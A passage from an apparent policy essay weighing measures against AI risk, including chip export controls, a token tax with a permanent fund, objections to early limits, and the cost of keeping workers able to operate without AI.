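Trade measures have carried over more directly. Barnett wants governments to allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections. The main aim is to keep chips traceable, but access to the equipment could also give countries a reason to accept inspections, much as trade restrictions led countries to join the Montreal Protocol.

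Payments have changed the most. The essay in Resources suggests wage insurance, retraining and wider health coverage for people who lose their jobs to AI, as well as a "token tax" on AI use. Some of the tax money would go into a permanent fund like those Norway and Alaska built from oil. Anthropic and OpenAI have called for such a fund.

These payments would help people who lose from the spread of AI, whereas Germany paid people who lost from the end of coal. A company that had built its business around a withdrawn model would get nothing. A token tax could make withdrawal harder, because a government that depends on the revenue has a reason to keep AI use high. Saving the money in a fund reduces this problem, as long as the fund isn't mostly invested in AI companies.

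### Objections to acting early

Early limits can mean giving up benefits. If a limit delays by two years a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, the delay will lead to 20,000 deaths, and nobody will know which patients would have survived. Croy argues that a less flexible approach can be more reasonable for urgent problems such as finding a cure for AIDS. Barnett's allowance for narrow training runs would preserve some medical research, but probably not all of it.

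Others object that nobody has established the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that many catastrophic scenarios depend on abilities that no AI system has shown, or on conditions that may never arise. They add that handing decisions to AI is not in itself a permanent loss of control, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement.

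The essay in Resources responds with the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about climate change, that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action. That is a good reason to act, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. It supports cheap measures, such as tracking chips and keeping some trained staff, better than it supports an immediate halt. Sienicki and Sienicki's point about replacing AI also supports those measures, since people can replace a system only if they have kept something to replace it with.

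The most practical objection is that reserves tend to disappear when money is short. After 2006, California bought mobile hospitals and thousands of ventilators for a possible flu pandemic. It cut the money for maintaining them during a budget crisis in 2011 and was short of ventilators when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

Keeping a reserve of people who can work without AI would also be expensive. Park and colleagues estimate that an AI-free day reduces that day's output by about 20%. In the insurance example, a worker handles 1,000 claims a month with AI and 200 without it, so the loss would be 80%. If the company handled a fifth of its claims by hand, its average cost would rise from $8 to $11.40 a claim. If it then lost the AI system, it would have 36 trained people instead of 20 and would still need 64 more.

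A competitor that kept no reserve could charge $3.40 less per claim. Requiring all insurers to keep one would remove that advantage, but only if a regulator checked that they complied. Three years after the FAA asked airlines for more manual flying, it had not checked whether they were complying.
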